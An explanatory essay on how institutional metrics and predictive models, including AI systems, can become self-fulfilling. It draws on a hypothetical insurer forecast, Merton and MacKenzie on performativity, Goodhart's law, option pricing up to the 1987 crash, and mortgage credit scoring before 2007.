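# How AI systems that optimise institutional metrics can make flawed metrics self-fulfilling

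## What it means for a metric to make itself true

A self-fulfilling metric is a measurement or prediction whose use moves recorded outcomes closer to it. Institutions depend on metrics because they cannot directly observe most of what they care about. A lender uses a credit score because it cannot know who will repay, and a health insurer uses a forecast length of stay because it cannot know in advance when a patient will be well. When people act on a number produced by an AI system, their actions affect the outcomes that are later recorded, so a flawed metric can look accurate when compared with those records.

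Suppose an insurer's model predicts that a patient with a broken hip will need 14 days in a nursing facility. The insurer stops paying on day 14. The family cannot afford the daily rate, so the patient goes home, and the file shows a stay of 14 days. Anyone who checks the model against the file will find a perfect prediction, and would find the same thing whether the patient had recovered or could barely stand. (The case is fictional, though it resembles the disputes over nH Predict, a tool that US insurers have used to forecast such stays.)

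The *underlying goal* is the patient's recovery, which the insurer cannot measure directly. The *proxy*, or metric, is the predicted length of stay. The *recorded outcome* is the 14 days in the file, which the insurer will use to judge the model and perhaps to retrain it. Agreement between the proxy and the recorded outcome may only be evidence of when the funding ended, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about recovery because both are counts of days. The insurer's model is an *AI optimiser*, a deployed AI system that predicts, ranks, prices or acts to improve a given metric.

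### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call this influence *performativity*. The word goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who wanted a name for utterances that do something rather than report something, such as "I apologize". In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses it for the causal influence of a prediction on its own target. This influence can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. A traffic service that forecasts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) points out that the strength of the influence also varies from case to case, so we learn very little about a system from knowing only that it is performative.

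Some institutions want their predictions to fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes US school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low chance. If the help works, pupils the model marked as likely dropouts graduate, and the model looks less accurate.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this sort of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave an answer that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. Suppose the outcome is a continuous function of the published prediction, y = R(ŷ), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The graph of R must then meet the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal, and a prediction at that point comes true after publication. Accurate forecasting is therefore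 possible in principle. But a fulfilled prediction is not necessarily a sign of insight, because the meeting point exists whether or not the outcome there is good. In the insurer's case, the graph runs along the diagonal for a long stretch. If the patient needs 20 days of care, forecasts of 9, 14 and 19 days would all have come true.

### Merton's prophecy and MacKenzie's four kinds

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for such cases. His 1948 paper, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defines it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. By contrast, he noted, predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. Merton worried most about the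 aftermath, which he called "a reign of error", because the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

His main subject was racial prejudice, for which he had evidence closer to a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that these workers broke strikes. Many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then took work from employers facing strikes, which gave the unionists evidence for their claim. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

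In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) generalises this reasoning into the condition that the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. He adds that at least some of the people involved must wrongly think their belief merely followed the facts. This mistake is reasonable, because many banks do fail because they are insolvent, and many pupils whom teachers rate highly really are able.

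The insurer's case differs from Merton's in two ways. First, Merton's bank became insolvent, so the whole prophecy came true. The insurer's forecast makes the 14-day stay come true, but not the assumption that makes the stay worth predicting, which is that 14 days are enough. Second, the forecast takes effect even if nobody believes it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how financial theory changed financial markets, argues that a model built into algorithms and procedures can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. Payment will stop on day 14 even if the claims clerk thinks the forecast is absurd.

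MacKenzie distinguishes four kinds of performativity. He wrote about economics, but the scheme carries over to the insurer's model easily enough.

| Kind | Meaning | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the model in practice | Claims staff consult the forecast |
| Effective | Using the model makes a difference | Patients leave on different days than they otherwise would |
| Barnesian | Using the model makes the world more like the model | Recorded stays move towards the forecast |
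| Counterperformativity | Using the model makes the world less like the model | Recorded stays move away from the forecast, say because facilities learn how to win extensions |

Barnesian performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who stressed how much of social life validates itself. For example, a metal disk is money if people treat it as money. A self-fulfilling metric is an institutional measurement that validates itself in the same way. Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both special cases of effective performativity, which is a special case of generic performativity.

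Stronger forms of performativity are harder to prove. Anyone can observe that an office uses a model, but the use may change nothing. MacKenzie mentions an argument that game theory was ornamental in this way in the US auctions of radio spectrum. To detect Barnesian performativity, he would compare conditions before and after people adopted the model. Even a clear move towards the model would be consistent with performativity but wouldn't prove it, since something else could have caused the change. He thinks certainty is mostly out of reach, but that the question is still worth investigating.

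MacKenzie also rejects the idea that enough authority can make any number true. He argues that if an algebra mistake had doubled the option prices in the Black-Scholes formula, traders who relied on it would have lost money and others would have profited from the gap, so the error could not have lasted. This kind of correction requires someone who gains by acting on the mistake. The patient who goes home too early may know that the forecast was wrong, but has no way to profit from the error.

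### How this differs from Goodhart's law

The most famous warning about metrics comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1970 his research suggested a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue for dropping direct limits on lending and using interest rates instead. The relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such relations misbehaved in most developed countries at the time, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975, he wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version,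 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the same decade, also covers damage to the activity being measured. The more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of his examples was police departments under pressure to raise their share of solved crimes. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

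Mathematicians have since tried to work out when Goodhart's law holds. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and examine what happens to G among the options with the highest M. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the metric loses its value only very slowly as selection gets tougher. If ξ occasionally takes extreme values, the top scorers may owe their scores mainly to ξ. Pushing the metric further then becomes useless for the goal (the "weak" form of the law) or harmful to it (the "strong" form). For these bad cases, they suggest as a rough guide that an institution whose metric has a correlation of 0.9 with its goal should not select more narrowly than the top 49%.

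That analysis mostly assumes that ξ is independent of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and also describes a "benign" form, in which the metric stops being informative among the top scorers while the goal keeps rising. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and how much harm it does depends on the metric's errors.

All of this work compares a metric with a goal, but a self-fulfilling metric also involves the recorded outcome. In the familiar Goodhart failure, the metric improves and the goal does not, and an institution that checks its outcome data has a fair chance of noticing. If a school teaches to one test, for instance, its pupils may do badly on another. A self-fulfilling metric is harder to catch this way because the outcome data shift to match it. Goodhart expected the observed regularity to collapse, but here the regularity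 the institution can see, between prediction and record, gets stronger. The link between the record and the goal breaks down, and nobody is measuring that link.

A metric can become self-fulfilling without anyone cheating. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this point to argue against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. They note that drivers who follow a route recommendation change the traffic without trying to manipulate anything. The patient's family was not gaming the insurer's metric either.

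### How both failures can happen at once

Suppose the insurer covers three patients with identical files who need 10, 14 and 18 days of care. Because the files are identical, the model predicts the average, 14 days, for each. On records from before anyone used the model, its errors add up to 8 days. Then the insurer begins to stop payment on the predicted day. The first patient still leaves after 10 days, but the other two leave on day 14, so the errors add up to 4 days, although the model has not changed.

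Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a formula that separates the two sources of accuracy:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk means expected error, θ is the new model, D(φ) is the data under the old arrangements and D(θ) is the data the new model brings about. The first term on the right measures how well the model fits the world as it was, and improving it is ordinary learning. The bracket measures how far the model has lowered its own error by changing the data, which is called steering. For the three patients, the sum in total days of error is 4 = 8 − 4, and steering accounts for all of the improvement.

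Retraining makes the problem worse. The average recorded stay is now 12⅔ days against a forecast of 14, so the model appears to overestimate how much care people need. The next version predicts 12⅔ days, the one after that about 11.8, and the forecasts keep falling towards 10. At 10 days, every patient leaves on the predicted day and the measured error is zero, but two of the three go home 4 and 8 days too early. If the insurer also counts shorter stays as a success, it has both a Goodhart failure and a self-fulfilling metric, and its dashboard shows improvements in length of stay and forecast accuracy.

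A prediction that retraining leaves unchanged, like the 10 days here, is a *stable point*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to an equilibrium of this kind. The class consists of algorithms whose average performance over time catches up with that of the best fixed model. The equilibrium may be a random mixture of several models, but the proof assumes nothing about how people respond to the predictions.

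*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial, though still hypothetical, example from medicine. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only those with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, and the gap in survival between the groups widens. The model's ability to rank patients by survival, which statisticians call discrimination, therefore gets no worse and may get better.

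A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would detect a problem in this case, because survival among the untreated patients falls below the forecast. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it changed no outcomes. But the hospital would probably then retrain the model on the new records and keep the same treatment rule, which would restore calibration with the lower survival built into the forecasts. A fall in accuracy is no more reliable as a sign of harm, since the same analysis includes models that help patients but become worse at distinguishing those who will survive from those who won't.

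### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone judging a deployed system therefore cannot begin with its accuracy. The questions below are ordered this way because each answer affects how to approach the next.

1. **What path leads from the system's output to the recorded outcome?** For the insurer it runs through the decision to stop payment. If there is no path at all, an ordinary accuracy check means what it appears to mean.
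2. **How strong is the effect?** Hardt writes the feedback strength as β, the distance the recorded outcome moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit. With the three patients, cutting the forecast from 13 days to 12 shortens the average recorded stay by two thirds of a day, so β is 2/3.
3. **Does the metric still track the underlying goal?** A strong loop could in principle hold patients to the right length of stay. Finding out takes an independent measure: evidence about recovery that neither the model nor the people judged by the metric can influence.
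4. **How will the loop end?** It may correct itself, as MacKenzie expects of a badly wrong option formula, or settle at a stable point and stay there for years. It may also break down suddenly.
5. **What can anyone do about it?** The answer depends on how much the institution has already built around the metric, since switching the system off can do damage of its own.

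## How option-pricing theory shaped its market, and how the fit ended in 1987

The best-documented case of a model becoming more accurate because people used it comes from the Chicago options market. Traders there began using a pricing formula in 1973, when market prices were far from the formula's. By the late 1970s typical prices were within about 2% of the formula's, but they moved away again after the crash of October 1987. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo trace this history and argue that the theory succeeded because the market changed in ways that suited its assumptions, and because traders used it to look for mispriced options. The market's records are good enough for us to check which parts of the theory came true.

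### What an option is worth

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to trade something at a price fixed in advance, called the strike price. A *call* is a right to buy and a *put* is a right to sell. People have traded options since at least the seventeenth century, using rules of thumb to price them. In the 1960s several researchers developed pricing formulas, but these required inputs that were very hard to estimate, such as the return investors expected from the underlying share and how strongly they disliked risk.

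The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy") removed the need for both inputs. They showed that a trader can copy an option by holding some of the underlying shares and adjusting the holding as the price moves. The option should therefore cost the same as copying it.

In a simplified example, a share costs $100 and moves up or down by $10 each month, so after two months it is worth $120, $100 or $80. Loans carry no interest. A trader sells a two-month call with a strike price of $100, which will cost her $20 if the share ends at $120 and nothing otherwise. She charges $5 for the call, borrows $45 and buys half a share.

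- **If the share rises to $110,** she borrows another $55 and buys the other half. She now has one share and owes $100. If the share ends at $120, she sells it, pays the option holder $20 and repays the debt. If it ends at $100, she sells it and repays the debt. Either way she has nothing left over and owes nothing.
- **If the share falls to $90,** she sells her half share for $45 and repays the loan. The option can no longer pay out, so again she comes out even.

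Copying the call therefore costs $5. If the call sold for $6, she would make a dollar without any risk, and other traders would do the same until the price fell. Nobody has to guess whether the share will go up, but the size of its moves does matter. If the share moved by $20 a month, the same call would be worth $10.

The number of shares that offsets one option is the option's *delta*. Here it starts at 0.5 and goes to 1 or 0 after the first month. In the full Black-Scholes-Merton model, the trader adjusts her holding continuously, which requires strong assumptions. Share prices must move without jumps, and their percentage changes must follow a bell curve of constant width (prices are log-normal). Trading must cost nothing and not affect prices. Traders must be able to borrow and lend at the same riskless rate, and to sell borrowed shares ("short selling") without penalty.

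The formula has one input that nobody can look up, the share's *volatility*, which is how much its price will fluctuate before the option expires. Volatility is usually given as a percentage per year. But a trader who knows the option's market price can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would give that price, called the option's *implied volatility*. In the example, a market price of $7 would imply monthly moves of $14. MacKenzie wrote in the mid-2000s that, for options on a share index, an implied volatility of 15% or less indicated normal conditions and 40% a deep crisis.

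A share can have only one volatility over a given period. So if the model is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. Checking whether the line was flat became the main test of the theory, and traders also used the line to make money.

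### How traders flattened the line

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein's securities firm had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices. On the first day, Gladstein found that calls were selling for 30 to 40% more than the model implied. He telephoned Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked the figures with Merton and replied that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to trade with.

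Black and Scholes had already seen signs of this gap when they tested their model on a broker's diaries from 1966 to 1969 and found that people who sold options generally got favourable prices. The formula did change the market, but MacKenzie cites work by Moore and Juh, and by Mixon, showing that broad features of the model were present in option prices before anyone had written it down.

Traders couldn't work out the formula in their heads, and they found even programmable calculators too slow for a crowded trading floor, so they used paper sheets. Black calculated theoretical prices and deltas on a computer and sold them on sheets, which traders rolled up tightly so that they could quickly check the relevant row. In 1975 a subscription covering 100 stocks cost $300 a month. Rubinstein, a financial economist who traded on the new options exchange in San Francisco in 1976, once compared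 the market prices on the screen with a sheet and found them identical. "Academics have triumphed," he thought. But such a close match was unusual, and traders would produce one just by copying prices from a sheet.

A strategy called spreading did more to move prices. Suppose a second call on the share in the example has a strike price of $110 and sells for $4. That price implies monthly moves of $13, while the first call's $5 price implies moves of $10. Both calls are on the same share, so at least one price must be wrong. A trader buys one $100 call and sells two $110 calls, which leaves him with $3. If the share ends at $120, the call he bought pays him $20 and the two he sold cost him $10 each. If it ends at $100 or $80, none of the calls pays anything, so he keeps the $3 in all three cases.

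The deltas determine the proportions, and Black's sheets came with instructions for working them out. Here the deltas are 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is two to one. Spreaders bought the options with low implied volatility, which raised their prices, and sold those with high implied volatility, which lowered theirs. This would have flattened the line.

Trading firms soon did this on a large scale. At O'Connor and Associates, floor traders on several exchanges reported implied volatilities to headquarters by hand signal. If one trader could buy options on the oil company Arco "on a 15" and another could buy options on Santa Fe "on a 13", the managers would prefer the second, assuming that oil shares were much alike. They could not have compared options this way without an option-pricing model to calculate the implied volatilities.

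Sceptics had to go along with this too. A seller who thought the formula's prices were too low could match them or lose business to someone who trusted them. The firms that guaranteed traders' deals also had a reason to look at deltas, since they would have to cover a bankrupt trader's losses. Gary Gastineau, who wrote the manual most used by newcomers, argued in 1975 that the model's prices tended to be too low. He still recommended Black's sheets as the best data available to the average investor. His own model might have been better, but he hadn't published its details.

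*Is Economics Performative?* (MacKenzie, 2009) uses option theory to clarify what it means to call economics performative. MacKenzie thinks the Black-Scholes formula prevailed over its rivals partly because of its academic standing, and partly because it was public and simple enough to talk about. One competing approach required estimates of six coefficients, whereas traders using Black-Scholes could argue about volatility alone.

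### What Rubinstein's tests measured

Rubinstein ran the most thorough test of the formula in this period, using part of a database of nearly all the prices quoted and paid on the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978. To avoid estimating volatility separately, he took pairs of options on the same share, found the volatility that best fitted both prices, and measured how far the prices still were from the formula. For options that differed only in strike price, the typical deviation was about 2%, though some were much larger. When options on share indices arrived in the 1980s, the deviations fell to about 1%. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross wrote that, judged by how well it explained the data, option pricing was the most successful theory in economics.

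The fit was remarkable, but MacKenzie noticed that Rubinstein was testing whether the line was flat when spreaders had been making money by flattening it. Traders were using Black's sheets to look for the same deviations that would have counted against the theory. Rubinstein's result shows that option prices agreed with one another in the way the formula required, but not whether the shares themselves moved as the theory assumed.

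The test also cannot prove that spreading caused the fit. Rubinstein's data begin more than three years after the exchange opened, so the evidence for a poor fit at the start comes from other sources, such as Gladstein's recollection and the broker's diaries. MacKenzie calls the evidence for the role of spreading circumstantial. A comparison by Moore and Juh counts against the alternative explanation that the formula was simply correct and any mature market would have arrived at the same prices. They found that options sold to retail investors in Johannesburg were mispriced about as much in modern times as in the early twentieth century. The formula was available in the modern Johannesburg market too, but Chicago also had open prices and professional traders who competed to exploit small errors.

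### Which assumptions became more realistic

Over the same years, trading conditions moved closer to those the model assumed. The most important change came in 1982, when futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, began trading. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Buying an index future worked like buying a large block of shares almost entirely with borrowed money, and selling one worked like a short sale.

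| Assumption | In the early 1970s | By the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Trading costs nothing | Brokers charged fixed commissions | Fixed commissions had ended in 1975, and index futures were cheaper than shares |
| Short selling carries no penalty | Brokers typically kept the interest on the proceeds | Pension funds lent shares more readily, and traders could sell index futures instead |
| Share prices do not jump, and extreme moves are very rare | Extreme moves were far more common than a bell curve allows | No comparable improvement |
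| Trades do not move prices | Reasonable for small orders | Still reasonable only for small orders |

MacKenzie gives the model little credit for the first two rows. He thinks technology, free-market politics and the 1980 election of President Reagan mattered more. But the model helped indirectly. Regulators in the 1960s had suspected that options were a form of gambling, and a former lawyer for the Chicago exchange told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes made the issue "fall away". This helped the exchange to thrive, and heavy trading there lowered costs, which made it worthwhile to trade on smaller deviations from the formula.

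Nothing similar happened with the assumptions in the last two rows. They became critical once large investors started using the theory to protect themselves against falling prices.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash

A pension fund that owns shares can protect itself by buying puts, which let it sell at a fixed price if the market falls. Portfolio insurance was a way to get similar protection without buying puts. The fund would copy a put the same way the trader in the earlier example copied a call.

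Suppose the fund has $105 and wants to be sure of having at least $100 after two months. It buys half a share for $50 and keeps $55 in cash. If the share rises to $110, the fund spends its cash on the other half and ends with a whole share worth either $120 or $100. If the share falls to $90, the fund sells its half for $45 and has $100 in cash. The fund therefore ends with at least $100 in every case, and the protection has cost $5, the difference between its initial $105 and the $100 price of a share.

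The plan depends on being able to sell at $90. If the share drops so fast that the fund can't find a buyer until the price is $80, it gets $40 for its half share and ends up with $95. A real put would give the fund a claim on whoever sold the put, but this fund has only a trading rule, which fails if nobody will trade with it at the expected price.

This is a modest risk for one small fund. But many large funds were following similar rules, which required them all to sell after the same fall in prices. Their sales would lower prices further, and the rules would then require more sales. Each fund had planned as if its trades would not move the market, but the funds' combined trades were large enough to move it. This is an example of *crowding*, in which many actors rely on the same or similar models and so act alike at the same time.

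The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, found that portfolio insurance had also encouraged funds to take more risk before the crash. Pension managers who adopted it typically put more money into shares as the market rose in 1987, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Their buying added to the rise.

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a larger-than-expected trade deficit and of proposed tax changes that would make corporate takeovers less attractive. By Friday evening the S&P 500 had lost more than 9% in a week. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, describes how portfolio insurers went into the weekend with an "overhang" of sales that their models called for but they had not yet made. Other investors expected these sales and tried to sell first.

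On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three insurers sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Excluding sales by market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, insurers accounted for roughly 40% of the futures sold that day. One seller, Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, acting for the General Motors pension fund, sold almost $1.1 billion of shares in 13 transactions of two million shares each, according to the magazine Financial History (2018).

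Most insurers preferred to sell index futures, which were cheaper to trade than shares, but this still put pressure on the stock market, because when futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares. By the end of the day, S&P 500 futures had fallen by 29% and the index by about 20%. Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that if share prices had been log-normal, the fall in futures would have had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

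The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Because the market could absorb ordinary sales, it had seemed able to absorb the insurers' sales too, so the insurers adopted a strategy that needed far more buyers than existed. Only 3% of American shares changed hands in the four trading days that ended on 19 October, yet the total value of all shares fell by about $1 trillion.

### How much did portfolio insurance matter?

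Investigators disagreed about this from the start. Carlson reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, saw several ways the insurers could have done harm. For example, other investors couldn't tell how much more selling the models would trigger, which may have made them reluctant to buy. A committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange concluded that insurance was one of many sources of selling and could not by itself explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the futures regulator went further, saying that the trades in his agency's data didn't match the downward spiral critics described.

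The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, since the insurers did much of their trading in its futures. But the committee was right that many others were selling too. The market also had operational problems. On Monday morning, many shares did not open on time, so published index values relied on old prices. Reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late. Futures traders faced demands for extra collateral about ten times the usual size, which left some firms with less money to trade. When Robert Shiller surveyed market participants soon afterwards, many said they had been reacting to the fall in prices rather than to any particular news.

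These explanations are compatible. Portfolio insurers could have started a fall that late reports and demands for cash then made worse. The selling figures make it hard to believe that portfolio insurance had no effect, but they don't show how far prices would have fallen without it. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can prove that it worsened the crash or show decisively that it played no part. If it did worsen the crash, a use of option theory helped produce the sort of price movement that the theory treated as practically impossible, which would be a case of counterperformativity.

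The crash also nearly destroyed the markets on which the theory depended. MacKenzie recounts that on a normal evening in the late 1980s, traders who had lost money paid about $120 million through the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to those who had gained. On the night of 19 October, the losing traders owed twenty times as much. By morning $400 million was still unpaid. Three minutes before trading was due to begin, a bank agreed to cover it.

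### The skew that replaced the flat line

When Rubinstein repeated his test on post-crash prices, the flat line had disappeared. Options that protect against a large fall in the index now had higher implied volatilities than other options. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew, and it still existed when MacKenzie was writing almost two decades later.

The skew arose partly because traders had learned that extreme falls happen and started to charge for them. But MacKenzie, citing work by Jackwerth, notes that it is too large for this to be the whole explanation. MacKenzie and Millo see it as a kind of collective defence by the options market against another crisis that might threaten the whole system.

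The skew makes it harder to argue that the formula had simply discovered the correct prices. After 1987, Chicago was still a mature market, with the same mathematics and better computers, but it settled on a different pattern. The flat line was therefore one possible way to price options, and it lasted while traders were willing to act on it. Traders still used the formula to quote implied volatilities, and the skew itself is a graph of implied volatility, which nobody could draw without an option-pricing model. In MacKenzie's terms, the model was still effectively performative after 1987 but no longer Barnesian.

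### What came true, and what did not

The historian of economics Nicolas Brisset has objected that the theory was never self-fulfilling, even before 1987. In his view, traders priced options according to a shared convention, but share prices never followed the process the theory assumed.

The theory has two parts. The first is a description of how share prices move, without jumps and with changes that follow a bell curve of constant width. The second is a formula for what an option must cost if shares move that way. The formula's price is fair only if the first part holds, because it is the cost of copying the option in a market where copying works. If shares can jump, copying may cost much more, and the formula's price is no longer fair even if every trader in Chicago charges it. A trader may still do well to use the formula as long as others do, much as a driver does well to keep to the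 same side of the road as everyone else. On this account, Rubinstein's 2% measures how closely traders followed the convention. It could have been just as small if the theory's description of shares had been badly wrong, and by most accounts it was wrong. Researchers had already found in the 1960s that extreme moves were much too common for a bell curve, and nothing option traders did afterwards made them rarer.

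MacKenzie's work contains a good reply. Barnesian performativity only requires the world to become more like the model, as option prices did, and doesn't require every assumption to come true. The comparison with a driving convention is also too loose, because people can drive on either side of the road, but traders could not have kept to a formula that doubled every price. Some of the assumptions also became more realistic, partly because of the trading the model encouraged.

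*The Scottish Verdict* (Healy, 2006), a review of MacKenzie's book, raises a different worry. Markets consist of things people do, so it is trivially true that people "perform" them, and performativity may be too easy to establish to be interesting. The options case meets a stricter test, because the theory predicted a specific pattern of prices. The evidence suggests that actual prices didn't fit that pattern at first, then came to fit it, and later stopped fitting it.

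But MacKenzie's reply succeeds by giving up the theory's claim about how shares move, which was the part that mattered most in October 1987. Option prices did come to follow the pattern the theory predicted, and some of the trading conditions it assumed also came about. The use of the formula probably helped to bring about both. But shares did not move as the theory claimed, and the formula's prices were fair only if they did. The close fit was therefore no evidence that sellers were charging enough for the risk of a crash. One crash can't settle how much they should have charged, either.

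This is the same split as in the insurer's case. The option prices were the recorded outcome, and they agreed with the formula for much the same reason that patients' stays agreed with the forecast. The independent measure was the behaviour of the shares, which anyone could have checked throughout. Gastineau stressed in 1975 that extreme moves were more frequent than the model allowed, but the line still got flatter after his warning.

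### Writing the effect as an equation

MacKenzie and Millo described this feedback in words. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, propose what they believe is the first quantitative model of performativity in financial markets. It concerns market makers, and in particular what happens when many of them value an asset in the same way. Their equation for the asset's price is

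ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW

Here s is the market price, r is the dominant model's valuation, and σdW is random noise. The term ε(r − s) pulls the price towards the valuation, and ε sets the strength of the pull. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the price.

If r stays fixed, the expected price after a time T is

E[s_T] = e^(−εT) s₀ + (1 − e^(−εT)) r

This is a weighted average of the starting price and the model's valuation, with more weight on the valuation as time passes. If an option initially sells for $7, the model values it at $5, and ε is 0.1 per day, the expected price is $6.81 after one day and $5.27 after 20 days.

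The weight on r is also the feedback strength β from the previous section, because raising the valuation by one dollar raises the expected price by 1 − e^(−εT) dollars. In the example, β is about 0.1 after a day and 0.86 after 20 days. So β depends on how long one waits to measure it, and measuring too soon can make a strong loop look weak.

The equation contains no term for what the asset is really worth. Kleitsikas and colleagues state that r is only the valuation implied by traders' strategies, so the price will converge on a bad valuation as readily as on a good one. With feedback, the variance of the future price levels off at σ²/2ε instead of growing with time as σ²T. A stronger pull therefore makes prices steadier as well as closer to the model, and an observer could easily take both as signs that the model described the market accurately.

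The paper also proves that there is a stable point, where a strategy remains the best choice in the market its own use creates. Away from that point, the pull makes price movements partly predictable, and traders who know about it can profit from those who don't. In simulations, traders who allowed for the effect consistently did better than those using a standard strategy as ε increased.

All of this follows from an equation that was assumed rather than estimated from market data, and that describes feedback in only one direction. Because ε is positive and constant, the price is always drawn towards the valuation. Because the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, a fall like that of 19 October 1987 is about as improbable in this model as in Black and Scholes's. The equation fits the years in which the line was getting flatter. To produce the crash as well, it would need a pull towards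 the valuation that weakens or reverses when too many traders try to sell at once.

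## How mortgage credit models failed once lending was built around them

American mortgage lending in the early 2000s relied on models as heavily as the Chicago options market did. Lenders set interest rates by credit score, and investors chose securities by their ratings. As with option prices, some of the market data came to fit the models better. Credit scores explained more and more of the variation in interest rates, and banks valued complicated securities similarly. But defaults moved further from the models' predictions, and by 2007 they were far higher than predicted.

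### From a mortgage to a rated security

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. *Securitisation* passes this risk to investors. The lender sells the loan, a bank pools it with thousands of others, and investors buy claims on the payments. The claims are divided into layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top, or senior, tranche loses money only after losses have used up every tranche below it. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's grade each tranche on a scale whose highest grade is AAA, and many large investors have rules that limit them mostly to the higher grades.

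The investors knew the borrowers mainly through numbers. The most important was the FICO score, which ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment, or worse, in the next two years. It uses their credit history but not their income or assets. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. Investors also saw the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the house's value.

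Economists call verifiable facts like these *hard information*. A loan officer can also pick up *soft information*, such as signs that an applicant may soon lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. The officer can't prove any of this to a distant investor, so the investor won't pay for it.

### What lenders stopped checking

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that lenders stopped gathering soft information because they planned to sell their loans. This would make a default model unreliable even if the borrowers stayed the same.

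Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for loans, and 20 would default if they got one. At first the lender keeps its loans, so it interviews everyone and turns away 15 of the 20. It makes 85 loans, 5 of which default, so its records show a default rate of about 6% for that score. Then the lender starts selling its loans to investors who price them by the score alone. Interviews now cost the lender money and earn it nothing, so it drops them and lends to all 100 applicants, 20% of whom default. The 6% rate depended on the interviews as well as the score, but the data included only the score.

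This can happen even when investors aren't naive. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors expect worse loans and pay less for them, but the lender still has no reason to interview applicants.

Nobody can directly observe how much soft information lenders collected, so the paper uses indirect evidence from securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) between 1997 and 2006. Over those years the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold for securitisation rose from about 30% to almost 85%. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, and this happened about three times as fast for scores below 600, where a loan officer's judgement should have mattered most.

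Interest rates came to follow credit scores more closely, partly because lenders no longer knew much else about their borrowers. An analyst in 2006 could easily have mistaken the closer fit for progress, since lenders seemed to be pricing loans more consistently and by objective criteria.

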